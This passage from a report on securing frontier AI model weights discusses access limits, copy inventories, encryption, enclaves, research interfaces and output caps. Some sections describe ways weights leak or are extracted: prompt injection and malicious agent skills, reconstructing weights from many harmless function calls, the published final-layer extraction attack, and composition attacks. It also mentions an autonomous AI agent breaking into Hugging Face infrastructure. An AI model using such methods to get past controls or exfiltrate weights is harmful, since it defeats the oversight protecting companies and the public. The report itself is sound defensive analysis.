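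Even with these weaknesses, the approval rule looks better than a moderate cut in the number of authorized people. A company with 100 authorized people and the rule would do worse than a company with 20 and no rule only if approvers missed more than about one malicious request in six. This comparison leaves out collusion and bypasses, which weaken the rule, but also the deterrent effect of having to explain oneself to a colleague.

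### Sorting staff by sensitivity

A cap on the number of people with access treats access as yes or no. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit behind the draft SL5 standard, instead gives every position in a company one of five sensitivity levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, based on how close the position comes to the most capable models and the systems that protect them. Employees at higher levels must meet stricter requirements.

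| Staff level | Obligations | Vetting and monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1, ordinary company access | Confidentiality agreement; consent to monitoring | Background form; periodic criminal checks and account audits; new screening every 18 months |
| SenL-2 | As for SenL-1 | Background form; periodic criminal checks and account audits |
| SenL-3 | Also report foreign contacts and accept limits on second jobs | Background form; closer monitoring |
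| SenL-4 | Also acknowledge the dual-authorization rule and give notice of travel | Also verified interviews with the employee and references |
| SenL-5, custodians of the weights | Also follow special custodian rules and accept restrictions after leaving | Interviews; intensive monitoring of work on restricted systems; new screening every 13 months |

SenL-5 custodians may enter the protected areas without an escort. Everyone else, including SenL-4 staff and suppliers, must be accompanied by a custodian, and two authorized people must be present at all times. For operations on the weights, the draft requires two-party authorization, which it calls dual authorization, and at least one of the two people must be a custodian. Companies can enforce this by splitting a cryptographic key between two people, so that neither can act alone even if the approval software fails.

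In the simple model, the levels are meant to lower *p* where it matters most. They also make collusion harder, since a thief who needs a second employee has to win over or deceive at least one of the most closely watched people in the company. The drawback is that a small group holds a great deal of power, and an attacker who learns the custodians' names knows whom to target with the $500,000 per person.

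The task force acknowledges the limits of private vetting. The draft's background form imitates the one the US government uses for security clearances, but a company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use. The task force leaves open whether that is enough against the most capable states or whether companies will need the government's help, and it proposes dual authorization partly to compensate for the limits on vetting. Oddly, the draft has custodians rescreened only every 13 months, while RAND calls for rescreening every six months at SL3, two levels lower. Continuous monitoring may make up for part of the difference.

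### Accounts that don't belong to people

So far *n* has included only employees, but the automated accounts that load or back up the weights can read them too. RAND asks security teams at SL2 and above to track which people, devices, services and processes have access, and to remove permissions that are no longer needed.

Leaving automated accounts out of the count can make a cut in access look much more effective than it is. Suppose 100 people and 300 automated accounts can read the weights, and each has a 0.1 percent yearly chance of falling into the wrong hands. The chance that at least one does so in a given year is 33 percent. If the company reduces the people to 20 and keeps all the automated accounts, the risk falls only to 27 percent, although the company could truthfully tell its board that it had cut the number of people with access by 80 percent.

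The assumption that a program is as risky as a person is only for illustration. A program can't act out of resentment or be coerced by threats. But it also can't become suspicious, its credentials may stay valid for years, and many programs can't use the physical security keys that protect employees' logins. Two-party authorization is also a poor fit, because a service that starts new copies of a model overnight can't wait for two people to approve each one. Instead, the company has to approve the program's code in advance and restrict what the program can do.

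AI agents are harder to classify. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands and using other software, usually with credentials provided by a person or company. If 20 authorized researchers each let ten agents work under their logins, 220 actors have access, but the access list still shows 20 names.

Outsiders can take over this kind of access through malicious software. In February 2026 the security firm Koi.ai examined ClawHub, an open marketplace where users download "skills", add-ons that teach an agent new tasks. The firm found that 824 of about 10,700 skills, nearly 8 percent, were malicious or unauthorized, according to a public comment by the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026), a Washington research institute. These skills looked harmless but secretly gave their makers access to everything the agent could reach. FDD also warns of prompt injection,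 in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, and the agent follows them instead of its user's.

The ClawHub case did not involve model weights, and a frontier company would presumably not let staff install unknown add-ons on machines that hold them. But the case does show that an honest owner can hand over all of an agent's permissions through one careless download. For an access list, what an agent can reach matters more than whether its owner is honest.

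Agents also violate the assumption of independence more than people do, because employees differ in temperament, while a hundred agents may all run on the same model. A hidden instruction that fools one of them will probably fool the rest, so a second agent is a poor choice of approver for the first. The SL5 draft warns about inputs designed to fool language models that review code.

Carlucci and colleagues assume that coding agents inside a frontier company can change its code and infrastructure, though a person normally has to review the code before it is merged. They could not tell from the public documents they studied who in such a company decides the access policy that the software enforces. Companies may well have someone who does this without saying so publicly. If they do not, permissions for new agents could accumulate as they do for employees who change teams.

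The SL5 draft counts misaligned or compromised models as a kind of insider, but leaves measures specific to misaligned models to later versions. It does keep experiments that AI models run themselves outside the weight enclaves, the isolated parts of the network that hold the weights, and it allows only tested and signed code inside the enclaves. A company can then use thousands of agents without adding them to the insiders who can read the weights.

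## How much does the risk fall when fewer copies exist?

A company that has cut its access list to 20 people may still have an old copy of the same model on a research server that the list doesn't cover. A thief needs only one copy, so the total number matters less than how well the company guards the least secure one.

### The weakest copy

Suppose a company keeps a model in three well-guarded storage locations, each with a 0.1 percent chance per year of losing the weights to a thief. A researcher has also left a copy on a server that nobody monitors, where the chance is 5 percent. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is

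$$1-(1-0.001)^3(1-0.05)\approx 5.3\%.$$

Closing one of the guarded locations, or making one ten times safer, lowers the risk to 5.2 percent. Deleting the forgotten copy lowers it to 0.3 percent. The inputs are invented, but whenever one location is much less secure than the rest, removing it lowers the risk far more than removing any other. Differences that large are probably more common among servers than among vetted employees, so the number of locations is a poorer measure of the risk than the number of people.

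RAND lists "additional (less secure) copies" as one of its 38 ways to steal weights, grouped with attacks that bypass the main security system. Some of these copies are deliberate, such as backups, but the security team doesn't know about them or hasn't protected them properly. Others are leftovers, such as a temporary copy that a researcher forgot to delete.

None of the examples in RAND's list involves model weights. A thief stole a laptop on which a US Department of Veterans Affairs employee kept personal data on 17.5 million people. In 2017, a Heathrow Airport employee dropped an unencrypted USB stick in the street that held details of security patrols and plans for protecting the Queen. Several companies threw away hard drives without properly destroying the data on them. The closest parallel to an AI company is Uber, where attackers got user data from database backups kept in a less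 secure environment than the one that ran the service.

Large files can escape notice too. In 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, including backups of employees' computers, because an access token covered more than its creator intended. A 250 GB model would fit in that space about 150 times. RAND counts this as a configuration error, but the backups were also extra copies of data that Microsoft guarded more carefully elsewhere.

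### An inventory

| Kind of copy | Why it exists | How a company can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Training checkpoints | To restart a run after a failure | Delete all but a few |
| Research copies | For experiments and debugging | Offer researchers a narrow interface instead |
| Fine-tuned versions | To adapt the model to a task | Store only the changes, where the method allows it |
| Compressed versions | To run the model more cheaply | Delete unused ones and guard the rest like the original |
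| Backups | To survive a fire, a fault or an attack | Keep one or two, encrypted |
| Copies at cloud partners and customers | To run the model on someone else's machines | Sell access to the model without handing over the files |
| Loaded copies | To answer users | Serve fewer requests |

Checkpoints can be the most numerous stored copies. A 90-day training run that saves one every hour produces 2,160. Most have little value, but those from the last days of the run are probably almost as capable as the finished model, so a thief would need only one of them.

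Fine-tuning produces copies that are easy to overlook. Some methods change every weight, so ten projects leave ten full models under ten different names. Software that searches the network for exact duplicates of the original won't find these models or compressed versions. Other methods leave the original weights alone and train a small add-on file, which is useless to a thief who doesn't have the original.

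Copies outside the company are the hardest to control. Critics have questioned, for example, whether Anthropic's protections cover the staff of its cloud partners.

### Copies loaded for serving

Take a model that needs 16 accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models, to hold one copy in memory. A company that serves it on 100,000 accelerators has loaded it

$$\frac{100{,}000}{16}=6{,}250 \text{ times}.$$

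If the chips are spread over ten data centers, the company could move them all into two. It would have fewer buildings to guard and fewer teams of administrators to vet, but it would still have 6,250 loaded copies. If it halved the number of copies while using the same chips and software, it could answer only about half as many requests.

An engineer can change the number of copies without changing the service much, but this does little for security. Spreading each copy over 64 accelerators would leave about 1,560 copies, but all 100,000 chips would still hold parts of the model. Compressing the model to fit on four accelerators would allow 25,000 copies, each a quarter of the size.

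The risk added by the loaded copies depends on the type of attack. Some attacks, such as bribing a technician to tamper with a server, work on only one group of machines at a time. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance per year of being compromised this way, 6,250 copies add about a 0.6 percent chance per year. A flaw in the serving software exposes every copy at once, so cutting the number of copies, even to ten, would do almost nothing to reduce that risk.

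Finished models also tend to run on machines that belong to someone else. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) point out in *CloakLM* that a model in training changes constantly and sits on a few tightly managed clusters, whereas a finished model stays in the memory of rented accelerators for long periods. They describe three ways an attacker could read that memory or the traffic to it without touching the serving software: from another computer on the same infrastructure, from another customer's accelerator on the same internal network, or through physical access to the server.

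Confidential computing protects the traffic and keeps unauthorized programs out of the memory. But Jain and colleagues note that the weights in that memory remain unencrypted, because decrypting them at every step would slow the chip too much, so someone who probes the hardware may still recover them. They say that confidential computing adds a delay of roughly 10 to 20 percent and that most models run without it.

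The CloakLM software scatters and shuffles the weights in memory so that a raw dump is hard to reassemble. In tests on Llama and Qwen models, it barely slowed the service. It is meant to make theft harder, but it doesn't stop an attacker who controls the serving machine's operating system. RAND sets a stricter standard at SL4, where the protected part of the chip should resist physical attack and run only audited code that cannot output the weights.

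### Counting keys instead of copies

Encryption works much better for stored copies. A thief who takes an encrypted file also needs the key, so ten encrypted backups are hardly more dangerous than one if the key is well protected. The company then has to count the places that hold the key and the people and programs that can use it.

The benefit of encrypting the weights depends on keeping the key away from the files. Suppose the file store and the key store each have a 1 percent chance per year of a breach. If different administrators run them and the breaches are independent, the chance that both are breached in the same year is 0.01 percent. If one administrator controls both, encryption gives little protection against that person.

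A key is also much easier to steal than a model. The 256-bit keys that RAND recommends from SL2 upward are only 32 bytes long, so an output limit designed to stop a terabyte would not stop them. A key could leak through a side channel, meaning signals such as a machine's power use or radio emissions. RAND notes that many experts think these channels carry too little data to leak full weights. Losing one key can undo all the protection, as when the accidental exposure of a decryption key made DVD encryption permanently useless, including on discs people already owned.

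Serving the model also complicates the count, because every program that loads the weights must be able to get them decrypted. At SL4, RAND recommends creating the decryption key inside the protected part of the chip and storing it only there, so that no administrator ever has it.

A company that has lost track of its encrypted backups can still make them unreadable, even those on drives thrown away years ago, by destroying every copy of the key used to encrypt them. This doesn't help with unencrypted copies, which are the most likely to be missing from the records.

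### Two leaks and the record of thefts

In 2024, RAND knew of one or two leaks of leading models, those of Meta's LLaMA and a Mistral model known as Miqu.

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four models with 7 to 65 billion weights, in February 2023. It gave the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved, for noncommercial use. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download them through a file-sharing network. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but users of the network were sending the files directly to each other, so there was no central server to delete them from. The largest model takes up about 130 GB at 16 bits per weight, so it fits on an ordinary hard drive.

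In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded Miqu, a model with 70 billion weights, to Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. People who tried it found it surprisingly close to GPT-4 on some tests and suspected that it came from the French company Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed this within days. He said that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked a compressed, watermarked version of an old model, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2. The watermark could help identify the file but did not prevent people from copying it. Mensch suggested that the user credit Mistral and did not demand that they remove the file.

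In both cases the developer gave complete files to outsiders, and one of them apparently passed the files on. Cutting the number of employees with access would not have prevented these leaks, but giving customers and researchers access through an interface probably would have. Each recipient is in effect a new storage location with its own administrators, and the risk adds up in the same way as it does for people with access. If there are 1,000 recipients and each has a 0.1 percent chance of leaking the files, the chance of a leak is 63 percent. Because the developers had chosen to distribute these models, the leaks provide little evidence about how well companies protect models they want to keep to themselves.

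The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. The two leaks don't contradict this, because the report treats leaks separately from theft and nobody is known to have broken into Meta or Mistral. The distinction matters less to a defender, since the weights end up in the wrong hands either way. Thefts may also have happened without being confirmed, since most operations by states never become public.

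Since then, one company has confirmed that intruders reached model weights. Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, had two breaches in October 2026 (Greig, 2026, *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*). In the first, a criminal group used stolen internal credentials. In the second, the attackers broke into an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines and reached the development environment from there.

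*警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) reports that the data the attackers reached included some customers' "incomplete" weights, while *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) calls the weights "unfinished". The difference matters because part of a weight file may be useless, but a checkpoint from an unfinished training run can be a working model. Fireworks found no evidence that the attackers had obtained customers' prompts or the models' answers. The second breach fits the weakest-copy argument well because the attackers got in through development machines at a supplier.

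Two other cases from 2026 are easy to mistake for thefts of weights. In July, an autonomous AI agent system broke into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and gained access to internal datasets and credentials. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) does not report stolen weights, though the company was still checking whether the breach had affected customers' data. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes how US agencies accused six Chinese companies in September of copying the abilities of American models on a large scale. The alleged method was distillation, or training a new model on another model's answers. Distillation needs no copy of the weights, so reducing the number of copies doesn't prevent it.

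### Why a company needs a register

A company can't restrict access to a copy it has lost track of, or apply most other controls to it. RAND calls centralizing the weights "a prerequisite for many other forms of security and control". An output limit, for example, applies only to the servers where someone has installed it. After a break-in, investigators need a list of copies to work out what the thief could have reached.

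A useful register would record where each copy is, who is responsible for it, which key protects it and when the company should delete it. It would have to include fine-tuned and compressed versions. Thieves could use the register to find copies, so the company should restrict access to it as well.

Keeping a register accurate requires searching for unregistered copies, and the results of two independent searches can be used to estimate roughly how many remain. Suppose one team finds 20 unregistered copies, another finds 15, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team found 12 of the first team's 20, or 60 percent. If it found the same share of all unregistered copies, there are 15 ÷ 0.6 = 25 in total. The teams have found 23 between them, so about two have not been found. The estimate will be too low if both teams overlook the same places, such as drives in a cupboard.

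An extra copy can help the defender if it is fake. RAND suggests placing fake weights on a poorly protected server that no employee has a reason to use, so that any attempt to open the files sets off an alarm. Many experts think such traps don't work. The traps seem more promising at a company with a good register, because its staff would have less reason to look for weights in odd places.

### The costs of concentration

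With fewer copies, a company is more likely to lose the model altogether. If each storage location has a 1 percent chance per year of losing its copy to fire, error or sabotage, and the model cost $200 million to train, the expected loss with one location is $2 million a year. A second independent location cuts the chance of losing both copies in the same year to 0.01 percent and the expected loss to $20,000, and a third cuts the expected loss to $200.

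Each location also gives thieves another chance to steal the weights. If each one adds 0.1 percentage points to the yearly risk of theft, the second location is worth having if a theft would cost less than about $2 billion. The third saves less than $20,000 a year, so it is worth having only if a theft would cost less than about $20 million. If these figures, which are invented but not absurd, were right, a company should keep a second location and give up the third. For a model that could help someone cause a catastrophe, even the second might be too risky unless the copy is encrypted and its key is stored elsewhere.

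A company that encrypts a model can lose it by losing the key. At SL5, RAND allows no system for recovering lost keys, because a thief could use it too. RAND also wants security at that level to take priority over keeping the service running, even during a serious failure. A company with paying customers will find this hard to accept, especially if it has moved its service into two data centers and one goes down.

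A central store is also an attractive target for sabotage. Someone who can alter the master copy could plant a hidden flaw that spreads to all 6,250 loaded copies the next time the machines fetch the weights. Serving machines can guard against this by comparing a digital fingerprint of the weights with a reference value before loading them. RAND requires a similar check at SL3 for the software that protects the weights. Fingerprints don't protect against physical destruction, which is a reason to put the second location far from the first.

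### Few locations and international agreements

Apart from reducing the risk of theft, keeping model weights in fewer places could also help countries verify that others are complying with an agreement to limit how they use advanced models. Scher and Thiergart (2024) write in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that inspectors would have to know about every running copy of a model and confirm that the agreed oversight applied to each. They consider securing the weights in a few monitored locations the most promising approach, and estimate that keeping them inside the data center where the model was trained could become feasible within one to five years.

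This requires stronger security than a company needs for its own purposes, because the developer or its government may be the one trying to smuggle a copy out. A register kept by the developer would not satisfy a suspicious foreign inspector. Scher and Thiergart also consider encrypting the weights so that only certain chips can decrypt them. The weights could then be kept in more locations, but they doubt that the chips would be secure enough. More speculatively, they suggest running a small part of every computation, such as one layer of the model, in a monitored center. Copies elsewhere would then be useless on their own unless someone could rebuild the missing part.

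## How can researchers use a model without being able to copy it?

A company that removes most of its researchers' access to the weight files has to give them another way to work. RAND describes three designs for SL3, and all access to any copy of the weights must follow at least one. In design A, researchers can call only functions that the security team has checked. In design B, they can run any code next to the weights, but very little data can leave. In design C, they can do whatever they like inside a room with no connection to the outside. A company's security team may reject any of the three as too weak, or add its own designs.

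### Design A: reviewed functions

The simplest reviewed function takes in text and returns tokens, which is how the public already uses chatbots. It can also return logits, the raw scores a model gives to every possible next token. This is enough for a lot of research, such as testing whether a model refuses dangerous requests, measuring its accuracy on exam questions or comparing two ways of asking for the same thing.

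Training requires more access. A training program runs the model on an example and calculates the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was. It then works backward through the layers to find how a small change in each number would change the loss. These rates of change are the gradients. RAND proposes to split the work between the researcher's computer and the server that holds the weights:

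1. The researcher sends embedding vectors, the lists of numbers that stand for the input tokens. The server runs the model forward and returns the output of the final layer.
2. The researcher calculates the loss, and the gradients for that final output, on their own machine.
3. The researcher sends those gradients to a second function. The server passes them back through the model and returns the gradients for the inputs.

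The server computes the gradients for the weights, so it can update the weights itself, although RAND does not spell out that step. The researcher chooses the training data and decides what counts as an error without receiving any weights. RAND thinks this could support most fine-tuning, including reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

Under Design A, researchers can run only experiments for which someone has written and reviewed a function. For example, the two training functions give access only to the two ends of the model, so a researcher who wants to examine a middle layer has to request a new function and wait. The company has to trust that its reviewers have thought of every way to misuse a function, that the code has no flaw that would let a caller run something else, and that whoever maintains the server won't quietly change it.

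### Many harmless answers can add up to the weights

A reviewer might approve a function after checking that it never copies the weight file. RAND warns that this test is much too weak. Take a function that returns a single weight when given its position. It could be handy for debugging, and one weight is worthless to a thief. But a model with 500 billion weights has only 500 billion positions, and a program making a million calls a second would get through them all in

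$$\frac{500\times10^{9}}{10^{6}} = 500{,}000 \text{ seconds} \approx 5.8 \text{ days}.$$

In RAND's other, less obvious example, researchers can run the model with any loss function they write, and the server returns only the loss. The loss is normally a single number that tracks how training is going, but whoever writes the function decides what the number represents, and RAND considers it easy for an engineer to extract the weights this way.

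The reviewer therefore has to ask what someone could learn from all the answers they could ever collect, including answers to questions they chose in order to be revealing. Simple counting helps a little. If the weights take up *W* bits and each answer contains at most *b* bits, nobody can reconstruct an arbitrary set of weights exactly from fewer than *W*/*b* answers. For a 1 TB model and 32-bit answers, that is

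$$\frac{8\times10^{12}}{32} = 250 \text{ billion answers}.$$

A limit of a million answers per researcher per year is far below this number. But the bound applies only to exact copies of the whole model, and a thief might be satisfied with a rough copy or a valuable part.

Ordinary public interfaces have leaked weights too. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered the final layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20 in fees and with only a paying customer's access. This layer converts the model's internal numbers into a score for each possible next token. The copy was nearly exact, apart from a mathematical ambiguity that doesn't affect the model's outputs. The team also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo (how many numbers it uses internally to represent each token), which OpenAI had kept secret. They estimated that recovering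 the final layer of one version of that model would cost about $2,000, but did not try. OpenAI had permitted the tests and confirmed the results, and the researchers then deleted the data.

The attack depended on optional features that let customers see and adjust the probabilities of individual tokens. OpenAI and Google, whose PaLM-2 model was also vulnerable, changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested defenses such as refusing requests that use both features together, adding noise to the probabilities and watching for suspicious patterns of queries. Some of these defenses make things harder for honest customers, who had used the features, for instance, to keep a model's answers within fixed limits.

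The final layer is only a small part of a model. In a model with the dimensions of Meta's largest LLaMA, it would have 8,192 × 32,000 weights, or about 262 million out of 65 billion (0.4 percent). Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extract more than this layer and no immediate practical use for it. But two of the most experienced companies had been offering these features to the public, which suggests that such leaks are easy to overlook.

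Reviewers under design A would have to judge functions that reveal more than text and probabilities. Earlier studies that Carlini and colleagues cite found that gradients are enough to copy a very small network almost exactly. Those methods don't work on production language models, but the findings support RAND's decision to limit the training functions to trusted researchers.

### Design B: any code, little output

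Under design B, the company puts the weights on a server with two connections. Researchers upload code and data through one, which lets nothing out, and receive their results through the other, which has a capped rate. With RAND's example of a cap, the data leaving the server in a year would total less than 1 percent of the size of the weights.

A limit on how much data can leave the server permits almost any experiment with a small result. Researchers may read every weight, record what happens in every layer or rewrite parts of the model, provided that the analysis runs on the server and only a summary leaves. They cannot take the raw recordings away. This makes exploratory work harder, because people look through a lot of data before they know what to summarize. RAND also expects that companies would need new tools to communicate results in less data and to stop researchers from using up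 their data allowance by accident.

The main advantage of design B is that nobody has to predict how someone might misuse a function, because the cap limits how many bytes can leave however the weights are used. But the company has to trust the cap, which must apply to all output, including error messages, logs and charts. It also has to trust the server's isolation, because design B gives unreviewed code full access to the weights. Code that escaped its restrictions and opened another connection could copy out all the weights.

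### Design C: a closed room

Design C is the secured room that RAND would open to at most 50 people. RAND considers it promising for the work that needs the most flexibility, though it costs more than the other designs and is harder to extend to many people. Researchers can't do anything that depends on the outside world, such as downloading missing software during an experiment, working from home or showing a result to a colleague in another city.

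The company has to trust its guards and searches to stop people from carrying the weights out on a digital device. RAND reasons that people can't carry much out in their heads or on paper, which is true of model weights. At 4 bits per weight, each weight can be written as a single character, so a model with 500 billion weights would fill about 167 million pages at 3,000 characters per page. But it would also fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail. RAND expects that keeping digital devices out may become harder over time.

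Similar rooms could let outsiders examine a model. Volkov, Schroeder de Witt and Ladish argue that auditors who can only exchange text with a model produce shallow audits, because they can't reliably search for inputs that make it misbehave. They also say interpretability is almost impossible without gradients. They suggest that auditors work in the kind of secure room where intelligence officers read secret documents. Visitors hand in their phones, the walls block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly check for devices left behind.

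Volkov and colleagues also propose a less strict option, a laptop that has no usable ports and can only connect to the company's research system. Its user can view results but can't save them to a drive, and the company can lock the laptop remotely if it notices strange behavior. Outside a guarded room, nothing stops the user from photographing the screen. Volkov and colleagues believe secure rooms could be cost-effective in universities and cities with many AI companies, but they did not calculate the costs or estimate how much the rooms would slow auditors down. The rooms would also need access to enough chips to run a frontier model. If those chips are in a distant data center, the connection to it has to be part of the isolated network.

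### Services that already work through an interface

Many researchers already train and study models without loading them onto their own machines. They do this to avoid the expense and trouble of running large models, not for security, but their tools show how much of this work researchers can do through an interface.

In October 2025 the American AI company Thinking Machines released Tinker, a service for fine-tuning open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights. According to InfoQ's *Thinking Machines Releases Tinker API for Flexible Model Fine-Tuning* (2025), it supports models as large as Qwen-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion weights. The researcher writes a short program that runs on an ordinary computer. The documentation from Thinking Machines lists four main calls:

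- `forward_backward` sends in training data, and the service runs the model and calculates the gradients.
- `optim_step` uses the gradients to update the model.
- `sample` produces text from the trained model.
- `save_state` stores the progress so far.

The service spreads the computation over many chips, and a researcher can switch to another model by changing one word in the program. Its design is close to RAND's design A, except that the service itself does both halves of the training step and doesn't have to return gradients.

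Tinker does not prevent copying, however. Its users can download the weights they have trained, and anyone can get the original models. A company that adapted the idea for secret weights would have to restrict downloads and limit what users can put into the loss function. The second restriction may be manageable because Tinker's built-in loss functions, which users select by name, cover most cases. The example in Thinking Machines' *TrainingClient*, a page of technical documentation, trains a small add-on without changing the original weights. A protected version might still let people download the add-on, which is of little use without the model it belongs to.

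Interpretability researchers have a similar service. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus et al., 2024) describes a pair of tools for studying the internals of open-weight models. A researcher writes an experiment on their own computer with NNsight. Instead of running the code there, NNsight converts it into an "intervention graph", a description of what to read or change at which points while the model runs. It sends the graph to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service that already has the model in memory. NDIF runs the model, carries out the steps in the graph and sends back the results.

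The arrangement also reduces the number of copies, because twenty researchers who would each have loaded their own can share one. A graph of defined steps should also be easier for a security team to check and record than an arbitrary program. But NDIF serves models whose weights are already public, so it doesn't need to stop users from reading out large amounts of internal data. A company with secret weights would have to add an output limit and decide which values a graph may return. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues have shown that people can study a model's internals remotely, but not that they can do so without learning the weights.

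### One experiment with the files and without them

A common interpretability experiment tries to change a model's behavior by adding a vector, a list of numbers, to one of its internal layers. Suppose a researcher wants to make a model more honest. They run it on 1,000 texts in which a speaker tells the truth and 1,000 in which the speaker lies, and record the numbers in a middle layer each time. If $\bar h_{\text{honest}}$ and $\bar h_{\text{lying}}$ are the averages of those numbers, the difference gives a direction that may correspond to honesty:

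$$v = \bar h_{\text{honest}} - \bar h_{\text{lying}}.$$

The researcher then runs the model on new questions, replacing the layer's numbers *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *α* sets the strength of the change, and checks whether the answers become more truthful.

With raw access, they load the weights, write perhaps a page of code and try different layers and values of *α* until something works. If the model has 8,192 numbers per token in that layer, stored in two bytes each, and the texts average 100 tokens, the recordings take up

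$$2{,}000 \times 100 \times 8{,}192 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 3.3 \text{ GB}.$$

The vector takes up only 16 KB and the test answers are a few pages of text, so almost all the data in the experiment is intermediate material that nobody needs to take away.

| Route | How the researcher gets the vector and tests it | What leaves the protected system |
|---|---|---|
| Design A | Calls two new reviewed functions, one that averages a layer over many texts and one that adds a vector to a layer | Text, if the server keeps the vector and gives it a name |
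| Design B | Uploads the same code they would run with raw access | Text and, if needed, the 16 KB vector |
| Design C | Runs the same code in the room | Whatever the room's rules allow, such as handwritten notes |
| A service like NDIF | Writes the same steps as an intervention graph | Only the values the graph requests |

In design B, the recordings have to stay on the server. At 400 KB an hour, one of RAND's example rates, they would take 341 days to download, while the vector would take under three minutes.

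All four routes can produce the same result if everything goes well, but they differ in what it takes to diagnose a problem. If the model starts to produce gibberish, a researcher with raw access can print some internal numbers and see that *α* is far too large, or that the code changed the wrong layer. In design B, the same check uses up some of the allowance, and in design A, it may require a function that doesn't exist yet.

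A security team would also have good reason to hesitate over some of these functions. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to copy more than the final layer, because the earlier layers transform numbers in complicated, nonlinear ways. Someone who can set a layer's inputs and read its outputs can study that layer on its own, which removes much of the difficulty. A reviewer might reasonably approve one function for changing a layer and another for reading one, but refuse to let anyone combine them freely. Returning only averages or text would help, but it would also prevent some legitimate experiments, so interpretability seems a poor fit for design A and a better one for B or C.

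### Weight enclaves

The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* combines features of all three designs. It places each weight enclave inside a larger company network that has no connection to the outside world. All work that needs direct access to the weights takes place in the enclave, and a physical cap limits how much data can leave it. Before any code runs there, the company must test it and then sign it, which means attaching a cryptographic mark that reveals any later change.

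The draft also bans interactive coding in the enclave. Researchers often work in a notebook, a program where they type a line of code, see the result and decide what to type next. In a weight enclave, they would have to write the whole experiment outside, perhaps try it on a less sensitive model, and submit it for testing and signing. If the honesty experiment then produced gibberish, each correction would have to go through the same process. This is stricter than RAND's design C, where people in the room can type whatever they want.

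Each enclave must be in a single facility. A company can have several enclaves, but it may not connect them directly by network, and it must move any data too large for the output cap on encrypted drives or similar media. The task force acknowledges that these rules could make it infeasible to train one model across several data centers, because the sites normally exchange updates constantly. It mentions a speculative alternative in which the sites exchange updates once a day by physical delivery.

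Researchers have more freedom in the rest of the network, where they can try out code that has not gone through full human review, as long as it runs on confined machines with limited privileges. The same rules apply to experiments that AI models run themselves, while the models' weights stay in the enclave. To limit outgoing data, the enclave can remove a model's written reasoning before sending an answer, or send only a general plan that less capable models outside the enclave carry out.

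Signing each piece of code separately doesn't prevent what the draft calls a composition attack, in which someone combines operations that are each safe and authorized into a sequence that leaks data. For example, one authorized operation might move data into working memory, and another might send out its contents. The number of possible sequences grows too quickly for people to review them all. With 50 permitted operations, there are 50⁵, or about 312 million, sequences of five.

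According to the draft, current AI chips have no mechanism to prevent this, but there are two possible remedies. The chip's built-in software could check that operations run only in an approved order, or engineers could merge many small operations into a few large blocks and verify that neither the blocks nor their combinations leak data. It is still unclear whether either remedy would work for training and interpretability, where the sequence of operations changes between experiments.

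### Protection inside the chip

The designs so far protect the weights from researchers, but not from the administrators who run the servers. Confidential computing is meant to protect the weights from them too. Anthropic has described two ways to apply it to AI. Either the accelerator has its own protected area, or a protected area in the server's CPU extends its protection to the accelerator. With the second approach, a weakness in the CPU can expose the model.

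Current products don't meet SL5's requirements. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators, for example, rely on a protected area in the CPU to isolate their memory and verify their code, according to the SL5 draft. It adds that commercial products come with no guarantee that they can withstand physical attacks. A 2024 research design, Ascend-CC, removes the need to trust the CPU, but the draft warns that such features take years to reach commercial chips. *AI Security Priorities* points out that even the most advanced systems depend on dozens of components, any one of which could expose the weights if an attacker compromised it. Most work on confidential computing has also focused on running finished models rather than on training or research.

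Better chips would not solve the problem of harmless-looking answers either. Confidential computing can ensure that only approved code handles the weights, but encryption doesn't protect them if that code returns any weight a researcher requests.

A stronger option is the tamperproof device that RAND proposes for SL5. It resembles the hardware security modules that protect the most important cryptographic keys on the internet, which use a key to sign messages but never reveal it, even to its owner. RAND expects a version for AI to be far more robust than its other proposals, because no group of insiders, however large, could do anything with the weights except call a few fixed functions. The hardware would restrict fine-tuning so tightly that even all the requests a device handles in its lifetime, taken together, could not reveal the weights. RAND does not say how to achieve this, or how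 much freedom it would leave researchers to change the model's loss function or structure.

*AI Security Priorities* proposes a more detailed version of the chip, called a secure weight module. It would have no operating system and would hold the weights in memory that can be written only once, separate from the memory for inputs and outputs. An independent monitor would raise an alarm if the chip did anything unexpected. The first version would only be able to run a model, so researchers would still need an enclave or a closed room for fine-tuning and interpretability. Companies that work on tamper resistance estimate that protection against the most capable states would take 18 months to four years to develop, and the complete module is probably several years away.

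Even if nobody could break into the module, the model's answers could reveal information about its weights. Cryptographers spent decades working out how a device can use a key without its outputs revealing the key, and *AI Security Priorities* notes that nobody has done the equivalent work for AI models. The possible defenses it lists include returning less detailed outputs, adding noise and watching for suspicious queries, similar to those that Carlini and colleagues suggested for public interfaces in 2024. These defenses may stop someone from reconstructing the weights, but an attacker could still use the answers to train an imitation.

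## How well do limits on outgoing data prevent theft?

Limiting outgoing data protects model weights because the weights are far larger than most of the data people need from a model. If a model fills a terabyte and the server that holds it can release only a few gigabytes a year, a thief who completely controls the server would still need centuries to get a full copy out through the network. The limit works even if the company doesn't notice the thief or know how they got in.

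### How long a theft would take

The time a thief needs is

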